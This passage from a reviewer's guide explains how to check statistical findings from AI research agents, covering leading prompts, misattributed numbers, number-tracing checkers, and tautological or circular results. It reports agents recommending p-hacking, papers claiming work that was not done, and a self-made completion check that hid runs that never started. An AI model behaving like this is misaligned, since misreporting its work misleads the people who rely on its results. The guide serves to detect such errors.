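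As a further check, Allen and Peterson graded each analysis from 0 to 9 on its methods and results, and again the best models' grades fell the most under pressure. This measure avoids the division, but a grade that starts low can't fall as far. The same patterns appeared when they relabelled the hospitals as shops, so the patterns are not peculiar to medical data, but the scoring problems remain.

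The models are also about a year old or older. In the test by Gunsilius and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a chance result less often than the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. If more capable models were generally easier to sway, the reverse would be expected, but this is only one pair of models. A model's accuracy on neutral questions does not guarantee accurate answers to slanted ones, but there isn't good evidence for choosing a weaker model in the hope that it will be harder to sway.

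### Leading questions at Meta

The requests in these experiments came from researchers who wanted to see what would happen, whereas *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes requests from people with products to launch. The paper's agent helps staff at Meta with A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Code that the company controls computes every number in the agent's reports, so the risk comes mainly from which numbers people ask for.

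One experimenter asked the agent, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another noticed that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Such prompts occasionally succeeded. In some sessions the agent itself recommended p-hacking, such as by suggesting that the experimenter drop days with unfavourable readings.

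A 28-day experiment contains 22 different seven-day periods. If the new version had no effect and the experimenter checked only the four separate weeks, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Checking all 22 periods makes it higher. The numbers reported for the chosen week would be correct, but readers of the report couldn't tell that other weeks had been checked unless someone had kept the original request.

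The request to remove the date is harder to judge, because there can be good reasons to exclude a day, such as a logging fault. The problem is that the experimenter knew how removing the date would change the result before looking for a reason to remove it. One test is to apply the proposed reason to every day of the experiment. If a logging fault justifies removing one day, it justifies removing every other day with the same fault, including days that supported the result the experimenter wanted.

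Meta now audits completed sessions for requests and proposed analyses that search across metrics or time periods for significance, exclude data after the fact, or extend an experiment once somebody has seen its results. The audit allows people to look anywhere when they are debugging, but a team that is deciding whether to launch a product should use only the metrics, the length of test and the definition of success that it chose in advance. Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions had such requests, or give any evidence that the audit reduced them.

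### Hostile requests distort findings too

Balani and Panda tested four instructions for interpreting results, including one that asked the model to be as critical as possible. They wrote four short summaries of statistical results: a clear effect, an apparent effect that disappeared after controlling for response length, a well-supported absence of effect, and a study too small to show whether there was an effect. A model interpreted each summary 30 times under each instruction, producing 480 reports, and a judge model compared the reports with the correct interpretations.

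The model almost never got the substance wrong under the neutral instruction. When told to be brutally critical and ignore positive interpretations, it cast unwarranted doubt on the clear effect in 29 of 30 reports. It cited reasons for suspicion without inventing any numbers. These included the sample size and the effect's similarity across all four types of task, which would more naturally count in the effect's favour. An instruction to be completely honest did no better than the neutral one. On the small study, it led to four errors in 30 reports, compared with one under the neutral instruction.

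When the instruction was to search for positive signs, the judge marked all 30 reports on the small study as wrong. Most of these reports didn't claim an effect, but described the result as a credible absence of effect, which such a small study can't establish either. Only the effect that failed its control produced no errors under any instruction, across 120 reports, perhaps because the summary stated outright that the effect had not survived.

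These percentages come from one model's readings of four summaries, as judged by another model, so the exact values may not carry over to other settings. But they suggest that a finding may still be sound even if it disappears when a reviewer asks an agent to attack it. The reviewer has to check whether the attack names a defect that somebody can verify.

### Checking a request in practice

The reviewer first reads the full prompt, including earlier messages and any attached document that mentions the hoped-for result, and notes whether it favours an outcome, calls for a striking result, or lets the agent choose what to report. If nobody kept the prompt, the reviewer should assume the findings were selected.

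Next, the reviewer compares the verdict with the estimates. The reviewer can cover the conclusion, look at the estimates and their intervals, and write down what they support under the rule in the plan. If the agent's verdict is stronger than what the reviewer wrote, the reviewer should find out whether the agent applied that rule, replaced it, or never had one.

Finally, the reviewer reruns the analysis in fresh sessions with neutral wording and with wording that favours the opposite result. Allen and Peterson recommend this kind of comparison. Each version should be run several times, because an agent's output varies even when the wording doesn't. If the verdicts change but the estimates don't, the wording is affecting the verdict. If the estimates also change, the reviewer needs to compare the code to see which choices changed them. Agreement across all the wordings suggests that the request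 didn't shape the finding, but the finding can still be wrong. In the eye study, six runs agreed because they shared the same mistake.

Suppose the summary of the invented honesty experiment came from this request:

> Variant C is our candidate for the next release. Please go through the results and pull out the best evidence that our honesty training is working.

Nothing here asks for a false statement. But the request names a favourite, assumes that the training works and asks for the best evidence, so an agent that reports the largest of 40 differences has done its job. A neutral version could read:

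> For each of variants A to D, report the difference from the baseline in the share of honest answers across all ten benchmarks, with a confidence interval widened to allow for four comparisons. Call a variant more honest only if its whole interval is above zero. If no variant meets this rule, say so in the first sentence. Then list all 40 differences on individual benchmarks, and label as exploratory any that you single out.

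This version specifies the measure, the comparison and the decision rule. Its author has already seen the results, so it isn't a true advance plan, but using all ten benchmarks leaves little room to favour variant C. The reviewer could also try the opposite wording and ask the agent to argue that none of the four methods made the model more honest.

Suppose variant C scores 1.1 points above the baseline across all 2,000 questions, and even the ordinary 95% interval, before any widening, runs from −1.9 to 4.1 points. The original request produced the finding "significantly more honest". The neutral request should produce "no variant meets the rule", and the opposite request might well produce "the training had no effect". Variant C's ten-point gain on benchmark 7 is the same in all three reports. The last finding also claims too much, because the interval includes a gain of about four points.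 A reviewer could replace all three with: "Across the ten benchmarks, variant C scored 1.1 points above the baseline, too small a difference to tell from noise in a test of this size."

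## Checking each claim against the files behind it

A reviewer should check where a number came from before asking whether it is statistically significant, because a significance test can't detect a number from the wrong run. In the summary of the invented honesty experiment, variant D "reaches 74% on benchmark 5". That score comes from the pilot, and in the main experiment variant D scored 67%. If the baseline scored 64% and the benchmark has 200 questions, the pilot score gives a ten-point gain with p = 0.03, while the main experiment's score gives a three-point gain with p = 0.53.

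### The procedure

The reviewer starts by listing every claim that the files could contradict. The invented summary contains eight results (five scores, two average grades and a p-value) and claims in words, such as "more honest".

For each number, the reviewer then finds the entry it came from and notes the run, the metric and the split, meaning the portion of the data it covers (for example, training questions or test questions). Simply searching for the number isn't enough. A search of the project folder for 0.74 might find these entries:

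| Run | Model and benchmark | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Variant D, benchmark 5 | Share of honest answers |
| Main experiment | Variant B, benchmark 9 | Share of honest answers |
| Main experiment | Variant D, benchmark 5 | Share of answers under 100 words |

The entry that matches the claim is variant D's share of honest answers on benchmark 5 in the main experiment, which is 0.67. Every other entry differs from the claim in at least one respect.

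Next, the reviewer recomputes the number from the most basic file available, preferably with fresh code, since rerunning the agent's script would repeat any mistake in it. Here that file is the list of 200 honesty grades, of which 134 (67%) are 5 or above. Comparing the report with the agent's log would be quicker but less reliable. In the eye study, one narrative matched a log in which a coding mistake had reversed the result.

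Finally, the reviewer compares the whole sentence with the table, including the direction and scope of the claim and any explanation given. The corrected sentence would be "Variant D scored 67% on benchmark 5, against 64% for the baseline." The reviewer considers whether the three-point difference is more than noise only after making this correction.

### Agents' papers often don't match their work

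*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out and write up research on open problems. Scientists, nearly all of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up and submitted a paper with its code and logs. A judge model, GPT-6-Astra, then checked every submission against a list of integrity criteria, such as whether the reported numbers traced to the logs. The agents had received these criteria in advance.

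Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6-Astra itself wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6-Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. Of the 114 that failed, 90 had a paper that didn't match its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one fault. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

A submission failed if it missed any one of its roughly 18 criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of its criteria but passed on only four of 15 papers. The agents' 84% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that most of what they wrote was wrong.

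Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It built its completion check from the script's list of runs, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. A reviewer who sees "all runs completed" should compare the runs with the original plan.

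### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the same submissions to find out what was wrong with the numbers. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211 claims, 158 traced to the right result, 47 used a number from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six used a number with no source in the files.

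Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real numbers in the wrong place. The sample deliberately included extra claims that an automatic checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. The other six may not have been invented either, since an agent can compute a number without saving it or quote one from another paper. Both annotators were on the research team, but they worked independently and agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled.

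The mix-ups were often simple. One claim gave 0.045 as the proposed method's error, but that number was a standard deviation from a different run. Another attributed the baseline's score of 0.9992 to the proposed method. The only match for a claimed cost multiplier of 1.57 was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

An automatic search of the files for the reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, depending on the sample, because an agent's folder contains so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the researchers altered reported numbers slightly, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a number in the files.

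There is similar evidence from finance. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer questions from company filings. One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the number held by just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

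Zhu and colleagues scored separately whether an agent had copied a number correctly and whether the number referred to what the agent said it did. Numbers that were copied correctly but described wrongly made up 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any check. This category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The range falls to 54% to 72% if claims that failed only because of a wrong computed result are left out. These errors affected only 5% to 15% of all claims scored, but more than half of the claims about group totals. A reviewer with little time should probably start with totals, averages and other numbers that have several near-identical neighbours.

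### Checking the context as well as the value

To catch misattributed numbers automatically, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the files. Let C be the set of words near the number in the paper, or its row label, column header and caption if it is in a table. Let E be the set of words in a matching entry's label and file path. The score is

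score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets and |C ∪ E| the number in either. Shared words raise the score, and long, generic labels lower it. The checker takes the best score among the matching entries and requires at least 0.12.

One paper reported that "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", a match that scored 0.38, and the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. The human annotators agreed with both decisions, although the second was close.

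A good score can still be a coincidence if a file has many similar numbers with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the number's last digits changed. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The checker certifies the claim only if the original number scores higher than every decoy.

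The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and the annotators judged 78 of these traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers had fixed the rules before labelling any claims, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. The context score contributed most to preventing misattribution. The decoys added no precision there, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

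The checker would probably miss the error in the invented summary, though. The claim's main words are "variant", "D", "benchmark" and "5". If the pilot entry's label contains those four plus "pilot", "honest" and "share", the score is 4 / (√7 × √4), or about 0.76, far above the threshold. Nothing in the claim identifies the main experiment, so the checker has no basis for rejecting the pilot entry. Naming the run beside each result makes a report easier for software or people to check.

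### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker trades coverage for precision, leaving most claims undecided. It certified only about 23% of claims, after correction for the sampling. The annotators judged 80 of the 126 labelled claims it did not certify to be traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong more often than right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 13, it had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. For six, neighbouring values in a dense grid of results matched equally well. For the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one. None of these problems is evidence about whether the agent reported its work honestly.

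*NumTrace* had a similar problem. After Zhu and colleagues fixed errors in their scoring program, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that passed the check on meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers. A reviewer who finds a surprisingly high error rate should first look for mistakes in the checking method.

A language model can help with the undecided claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and candidate entries that the annotators had seen. The three methods compare as follows on the 211 claims:

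| Method | Traceable claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 100% | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 |
| Context and decoy checker | 49% | 7 of 53 |

The model accepted nearly all the sound claims but also more than a third of the unsupported ones. The two methods work better together. Of the 129 claims the researchers had not used for tuning, 52 passed both checks, and 51 of those were traceable. A reviewer could accept the claims that pass both checks, use the model to sort the rest, and spend most of the time on the ones it rejects.

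### Integrity verdicts depend on the judge

A verdict on a whole report is less dependable than a check of its individual claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria. It passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6-Astra, had passed six. The two agreed on 22 of the 30 verdicts. Both judged the OpenAI agents' submissions cleanest, then Anthropic's, then those of the open-weight models, so the original ranking did not come just from GPT-6-Astra favouring OpenAI's models.

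Small differences in a judge's strictness have large effects when a paper fails for missing a single criterion. If a paper has 18 criteria and a judge independently passes each one 95% of the time, the paper has a 40% chance of passing. At 98%, the chance is 70%. The researchers did not determine which judge was right where the judges disagreed, so the figure of 21 in 135 partly reflects the choice of judge. The list of failed criteria is more useful to a reviewer than the verdict, because the reviewer can check each one.

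A judge may also look at only a few of the numbers. About 2.4 of the integrity criteria per submission were about tracing numbers, and these mostly covered headline results. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well on them as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results more carefully than the rest, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of the model's claims to test it.

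In a long report, it makes sense to check all the headline numbers and a random sample of the others. The sample needs to be fairly large, because if a reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen numbers and finds no errors, up to about 14% of the remaining numbers could still be wrong (at 95% confidence).

### Explanations that contradict the agent's own table

A sentence can quote the right number and explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reached a simulated detector buried in ice. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 20 times, and two Gemini 2.5 models did it four times each. In four of the 20 Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs, the agent reached a result that held up on its own data but defended it with an explanation that the data contradicted.

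In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the spread of arrival times as the best way to tell the particles apart. It explained that a muon emits light all along its track, which spreads the arrival times over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In the agent's own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, well below the claimed range and barely different from the 6.52 nanoseconds for electrons. The agent also dismissed a better measure, the share of light arriving in the first nanosecond, as unreliable, although its table showed a higher share for muons at all three distances.

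The same agent had just cited the data to reject a false statement that Eulig had planted in the prompt. An agent that corrects its user's mistake may still not check its own explanation against the data.

Eulig proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction and checking it in a setting the agent did not use as support. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that electrons had the wider spread at every distance. That was true at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73), but muons had the wider spread at 20 metres (10.25 against 9.10) and at 25 metres. The agent had already produced these numbers, so the check required only reading two more rows. Claims with words like "all", "consistently" and "robust" are good candidates for this check.

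This check flagged four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required a better measure, which Eulig already knew but a reviewer of new research may not. Eulig designed the checks after identifying the cases, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new ones. The models are also old, and the counts are too small to estimate a rate.

A contradiction in the table may itself be noise. In one of the four cases, the agent's explanation failed at 25 metres in its own run, but the predicted order returned when Eulig pooled data from many runs. The agent was still wrong to call the pattern robust on the evidence it had. But a reviewer should investigate a contradictory row before rejecting the explanation.

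### When only the report is available

Some checks don't need any files. Statcheck, a program for finding errors in psychology papers, recalculates the p-value from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom, then compares it with the reported p-value. It allows for rounding. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.0 and p < .05, the recalculated p-value is .055. Statcheck doesn't flag this result because the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, which gives a p-value of .0498.

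In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers with results it could read contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency that may have changed the conclusion. But statcheck reads only results in a standard format and usually misses those in tables. It can also wrongly flag p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

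The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, flags averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. Each benchmark in the invented experiment has 200 questions, so scores can only be multiples of 0.5%, and a reported score of 71.3% would be an error.

Every score in the invented summary would pass this test, including the 74%. Statcheck couldn't check variant C's p-value because the summary gives no test statistic, but recalculating it by hand from 142 and 122 honest answers out of 200 gives 0.03. These checks can show that a report contradicts itself, but not that a possible, consistent number came from the experiment the report describes.

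### Preventing the errors

It is better to stop an agent from typing numbers into a report at all. Daley and colleagues describe Meta's agent for A/B tests, in which the model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but code does the computing. When a team asks for a daily report on its experiment, the model first looks up which dates have data, then requests results for those dates. The tools reject any date outside the experiment before producing a number.

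The model then fills in a report template. The system releases the report only if every section has content and every table and figure links to an artifact, meaning a saved output from one of the analysis tools. Otherwise, the system returns an error and the model has to repair the report. Before Meta introduced this rule, the agent sometimes produced tables that no longer matched the evidence behind them.

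The evidence for the design is encouraging but limited. In a controlled comparison, reports made with the template were more consistent across runs, but consistent reports can still be wrong. Meta also connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template and no artifacts to cite. A judge model rated its answers there as noticeably less accurate. Daley and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing constraints, but they give no figures, and forum questions may simply be harder.

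Smaller teams can adopt parts of this. In *ReasModel* (2026), a system of agents for mathematical modelling, code that the model may not edit saves a record beside each output file, listing the program that made it, its column headings and its inputs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) comes with a table that maps reported numbers to their source fields and rounding rules. A reviewer can ask for such a table with any report. An agent can produce one with little effort, but code should fill it in, because the agent may record the wrong source for a number.

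These designs control the numbers better than the text around them. Meta's rule applies to tables and figures, so the model could still describe a correct table wrongly. In the invented experiment, a template would have inserted variant D's score from a named run. The agent could still have chosen the pilot, but the report would then have shown readers the word "pilot" beside the 74%.

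## Spotting findings that are true by construction or do not matter

The invented summary's sentence about flagged answers would pass every check against the files, because its averages, 1.4 and 7.2, are correct and come from the right run. Recomputing them won't reveal that the sentence is true by construction, so the reviewer has to read how the script defines the flag.

### The test for a tautology

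The test is to describe a result that would have contradicted the finding and check whether the definitions allowed it. Here, that result would be flagged answers with grades as high as the others, which the script's cut-off of 3 rules out. Grades picked at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10 would average 1.0 for flagged answers and 6.5 for the rest, a gap almost as wide as the one in the summary.

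The researchers could turn this into a real finding by asking people to mark deceptive answers without seeing the grades. The grading model might then disagree with those people.

Often the definitions make one outcome much more likely without guaranteeing it. The reviewer should therefore also ask what result the same calculation would give if the supposed cause had no effect. Simple arithmetic is enough to work this out in several of the cases below, and where it isn't, the reviewer can rerun the analysis on shuffled data.

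### Groups defined by the outcome

An analysis goes wrong when the outcome decides which cases the analyst sees. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) builds this problem into a game in which agents design drones but see damage only on the drones that survive. In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive more often. The agent sees many survivors with broken antennas and may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones less likely to survive.

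Across 30 agents, only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The game also requires the agent to work out a hidden mechanism from 200 test drones, so an agent might notice the problem more often in an ordinary table. But the same problem occurs in experiment logs, where an agent that reads only completed training runs can't tell which settings make runs crash.

### Predictors computed from the target

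Suppose an agent compares each answer's honesty grade under the baseline with its grade under variant C, and reports: "The answers that improved most also ended up with the highest grades (r = 0.7)." Here r is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The finding sounds informative, but the final grade is part of both quantities, because the improvement is the final grade minus the baseline grade. If the two sets of grades are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ with each other, then

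r = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The correlation r is 0.71 when the grades are unrelated (ρ = 0) and still 0.5 when ρ = 0.5. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes the same error in studies that correlate a neuron's response after a treatment with the change in its response. A reviewer can catch it by listing what goes into each variable and looking for anything that appears in both.

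### Circular analysis

Circular analysis, or "double dipping", means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to test it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how badly this can distort results. They used brain scans of people who were judging either whether pictures were animate or whether they were pleasant, and tried to tell from the scans which judgement a person was making. They first used all the data to pick out the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently under different conditions. They then split the data, fitted a decoder to one half and tested it on the other, which had already been used to choose the voxels. The decoder was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

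The classifier was just as accurate when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. They had split the data into halves only after using all of it to choose the voxels, which favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree across the halves. When they chose the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the kind of judgement also fell to chance, so the circular analysis had created that effect. It had only exaggerated the effect for the category of picture, where accuracy fell to about 75% and remained significant.

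Kriegeskorte and his co-authors found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not think all 57 papers' main claims were wrong, since a paper's conclusion may not depend on the distorted result.

A reviewer therefore can't rely on a statement that an agent "tested on held-out data". If the agent used the whole dataset to choose its features, prompts or subgroups, nothing was held out. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) avoids this problem. It looked for phrases that mark failing answers during a language model's training. In one small model's answers to school mathematics problems, these phrases included "there's a mistake", and answers containing them succeeded 24% of the time, against 44% for the rest. The study picked the phrases from earlier training steps and measured success on later ones. If it had used the same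 steps for both, phrases that appeared in failing answers by chance would also have seemed to predict failure.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly with probability 0.62. In one run, it fails about 380 of them. An agent reruns the same model on only those questions, and this time the model gets about 236 right. Its score on them has risen from 0% to 62% without any improvement in the model.

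On a rerun, it fails about 236 of the 620 questions it got right the first time, so the score over all 1,000 questions stays at 62%. This is regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, because the luck that contributed to the result doesn't carry over. You can catch the error here with the test for a tautology, because a score of 0% can't fall.

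The gain is so large because the model is equally unsure of every question. More generally, if it solves question i with probability pᵢ, its expected score on a rerun of the failures is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to the top line. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes tests of small coding agents in which the unchanged baseline attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. The reported variation between runs implies that the baseline would fail about 103 tasks in a typical run and solve about 7 of those on a rerun. Rerunning only the failed tasks would therefore show an apparent gain of 6 or 7 points, which is far less than 62 but large enough to be mistaken for an improvement.

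The simplest remedy is to score all the questions again, including the ones the model got right. If the researchers want to study only the failures, they need a control that reruns them without the new method. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small language models could correct their wrong answers using hints they had generated. In the control, the researchers replaced the hint with a plain instruction to try again, and accuracy still rose by 2.45% on average. The instruction also told the model that its first answer was wrong, which reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question.

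Regression to the mean is harder to see when an agent splits the data by starting score. In an example from Makin and Orban de Xivry, researchers divide neurons into quiet and active groups before a treatment. Afterwards the quiet neurons are more active and the active ones are quieter, a pattern that noise alone can produce. An agent summarizing a results table might easily write "The training helped most where the baseline was weakest", and that claim needs the same scrutiny.

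### Familiar incidents and new ones

The unfair comparison is less obvious in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026). Kubernetes is software for running applications across many computers, and the team's agent diagnoses and repairs faults in it. Before acting, the agent retrieves reports of similar past incidents. An early analysis of a month of real incidents compared those where the agent had found relevant reports with those where it hadn't, and credited retrieval with a 19% improvement.

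The agent can find a relevant report only if it has dealt with a similar incident before, so the analysis compared familiar incidents with new ones. If an agent resolves 80% of familiar incidents and 60% of new ones, with or without the reports, this analysis will show a 20-point benefit from retrieval. A positive result was likely even if the reports were useless, though the definitions didn't guarantee one.

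For a proper control, Odmark and colleagues deliberately caused each of the same three faults 20 times with retrieval on and 20 times with it off. They scored every run from 0 to 1 for detecting, diagnosing and fixing the fault without causing new problems. The average was 0.801 with retrieval and 0.762 without. With 60 runs in each group, the difference of 0.039 was not significant.

It would also be wrong to report that retrieval doesn't work, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10 points and a useful benefit is still possible. For one of the three faults, a key missing from a stored secret such as a password file, retrieval helped significantly in this test and again in a later one. The controlled test used three chosen faults rather than the month's real incidents, so the drop from 19% to 3.9 points may partly reflect the different faults.

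### Would an informed reader have predicted it?

A finding that could have come out differently may still be trivial. The reviewer can ask whether an informed reader would have predicted it, whether it beats a simple baseline, and whether the effect is large enough to change a decision.

A tiny p-value doesn't help with the first question, because obvious facts often have the smallest p-values. *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking* gives examples from published papers. One paper reported a very low p-value for the link between depression and suicidality. Another, on music and verbal learning, reported that participants learned, with p < .001. Neither result was the point of its paper, and the researchers seem to have included them to show that the data looked normal. Predictable results are useful for that, provided the write-up doesn't present them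 as discoveries.

Most results look predictable once we know them, so the reviewer should ask a colleague who knows the field but hasn't seen the results to predict them. The colleague can read the question and the set-up, then guess the direction and rough size of the effect. A finding that anyone would guess, such as that scores vary across benchmarks, probably adds little. If the colleague gets the direction right but is far off on the size, the size may be the real finding.

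In *Kosmos*, their announcement of an AI system for scientific research, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn that the system often pursues "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". In their experience, this is more likely in longer runs. They also report that 79.4% of the system's conclusions were accurate, but readers can infer little from that figure about how many were worth knowing.

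### Does it beat a simple baseline?

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested several of Kosmos's claims against randomly chosen genes. Kosmos had proposed that the average activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. In data on 248 patients, the recurrence rate was 2.46 times as high for each one-unit rise in this average (p = 0.007). But 37% of 5,000 random sets of 12 genes had an effect at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so almost any set may carry some information about the outcome.

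Kosmos's 12 genes did better on another measure. They beat about 98% of the random gene sets at predicting which of two patients would have a recurrence first. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result uncertain. They rejected a different claim, about how cells respond to radiation, because 76% of random gene sets matched it.

Kosmos claimed that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted part of the radiation response in 16 breast cancer cell lines, and this was counted as a success. The correlation was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. But this test used the same dataset that Kosmos had analysed, and 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39 genes. A search through the data for a strong predictor would probably have found one even if no gene mattered. Comparing a finding with a simple baseline doesn't rule out circular analysis, so the CDO1 claim needs a test on new data.

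The right baseline depends on what readers already know. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that more than 3,000 studies in that field may have presented existing knowledge as new discovery. It recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that includes the known facts. For a claim that a new classifier detects deceptive answers, the baseline might be a rule that uses only answer length.

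### Is the effect large enough to matter?

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change what somebody does. It comes from the decision and not from the data. Suppose the developer in the invented experiment would adopt a new training method only if it raised the share of honest answers by at least 2 points, because anything less wouldn't justify the cost. The reviewer can then compare the whole confidence interval with both zero and 2:

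| Questions per model | Gain in points (95% interval) | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.4) | 0.00001 | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| 2,000 | 1.1 (−1.9 to 4.1) | 0.47 | The data can't settle the question |
| 2,000 | 3.5 (0.5 to 6.5) | 0.02 | There is a gain, but it may be too small to matter |
| 2,000 | 5.5 (2.5 to 8.5) | 0.0003 | There is a gain, and it is large enough to matter |

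The least useful gain can have the smallest p-value, because p-values depend on sample size as well as the size of the gain. With 2,000 questions per model, a gain of 0.3 points would have a p-value of about 0.85. But an agent that reads dashboards covering millions of users will find many differences this small, and it can correctly call all of them statistically significant.

Variant C's measured gain of 1.1 points across all ten benchmarks is too uncertain to show either a real gain or the absence of one. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend equivalence tests for researchers who want to claim there is no meaningful effect. These tests check whether the data rule out every effect larger than a stated size, as the million-question comparison does for gains of 2 points or more.

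Someone should decide how large an effect must be to matter before seeing the results, or they will tend to set the threshold just below whatever effect the agent found. A very low threshold can be appropriate. If a model gives 100 million answers a day, a difference of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 300,000 answers a day, which could matter a great deal if the wrong ones are dangerous.

### Averages that hide harm

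If variant C gained 2 points on nine benchmarks and lost 10 on the tenth, its average would still rise by 0.8 points. "Variant C is slightly more honest overall" would be correct, but a reader would not learn about the loss from it.

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe an agent that had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in regions that rarely burn. Lowering the predictions helped there but could do damage in boreal forest, which does burn. The agent produced two versions of this fix:

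| Version | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

Anyone choosing by the global score would take the aggressive version. A separate judge model rejected it based on the regional results, and the run kept the gentle one. Srinivasan and Paragiri conclude that the global score ranked the two versions in the wrong order. But the scores differ by only 0.0007, which they accept is within the noise, so a fairer conclusion is that the global score couldn't distinguish them. They present this as one clean instance, and it doesn't show how often averages mislead agents.

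*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar problem in alignment research. It examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it worse on others. The pooled results showed no harm, but separating the test cases by context showed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

A reviewer should therefore name the groups that matter to the decision before looking at the results, then ask for results on each one. Otherwise, a ten-point loss on one benchmark could be just as much due to chance as variant C's ten-point gain.

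### Can models recognize these faults?

There seem to be no published tests of whether models can tell that a true sentence in a write-up is trivial or tautological. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, comes close in one respect because it includes a check for reasoning that merely restates its conclusion. Most of the relevant evidence is about experiment designs.

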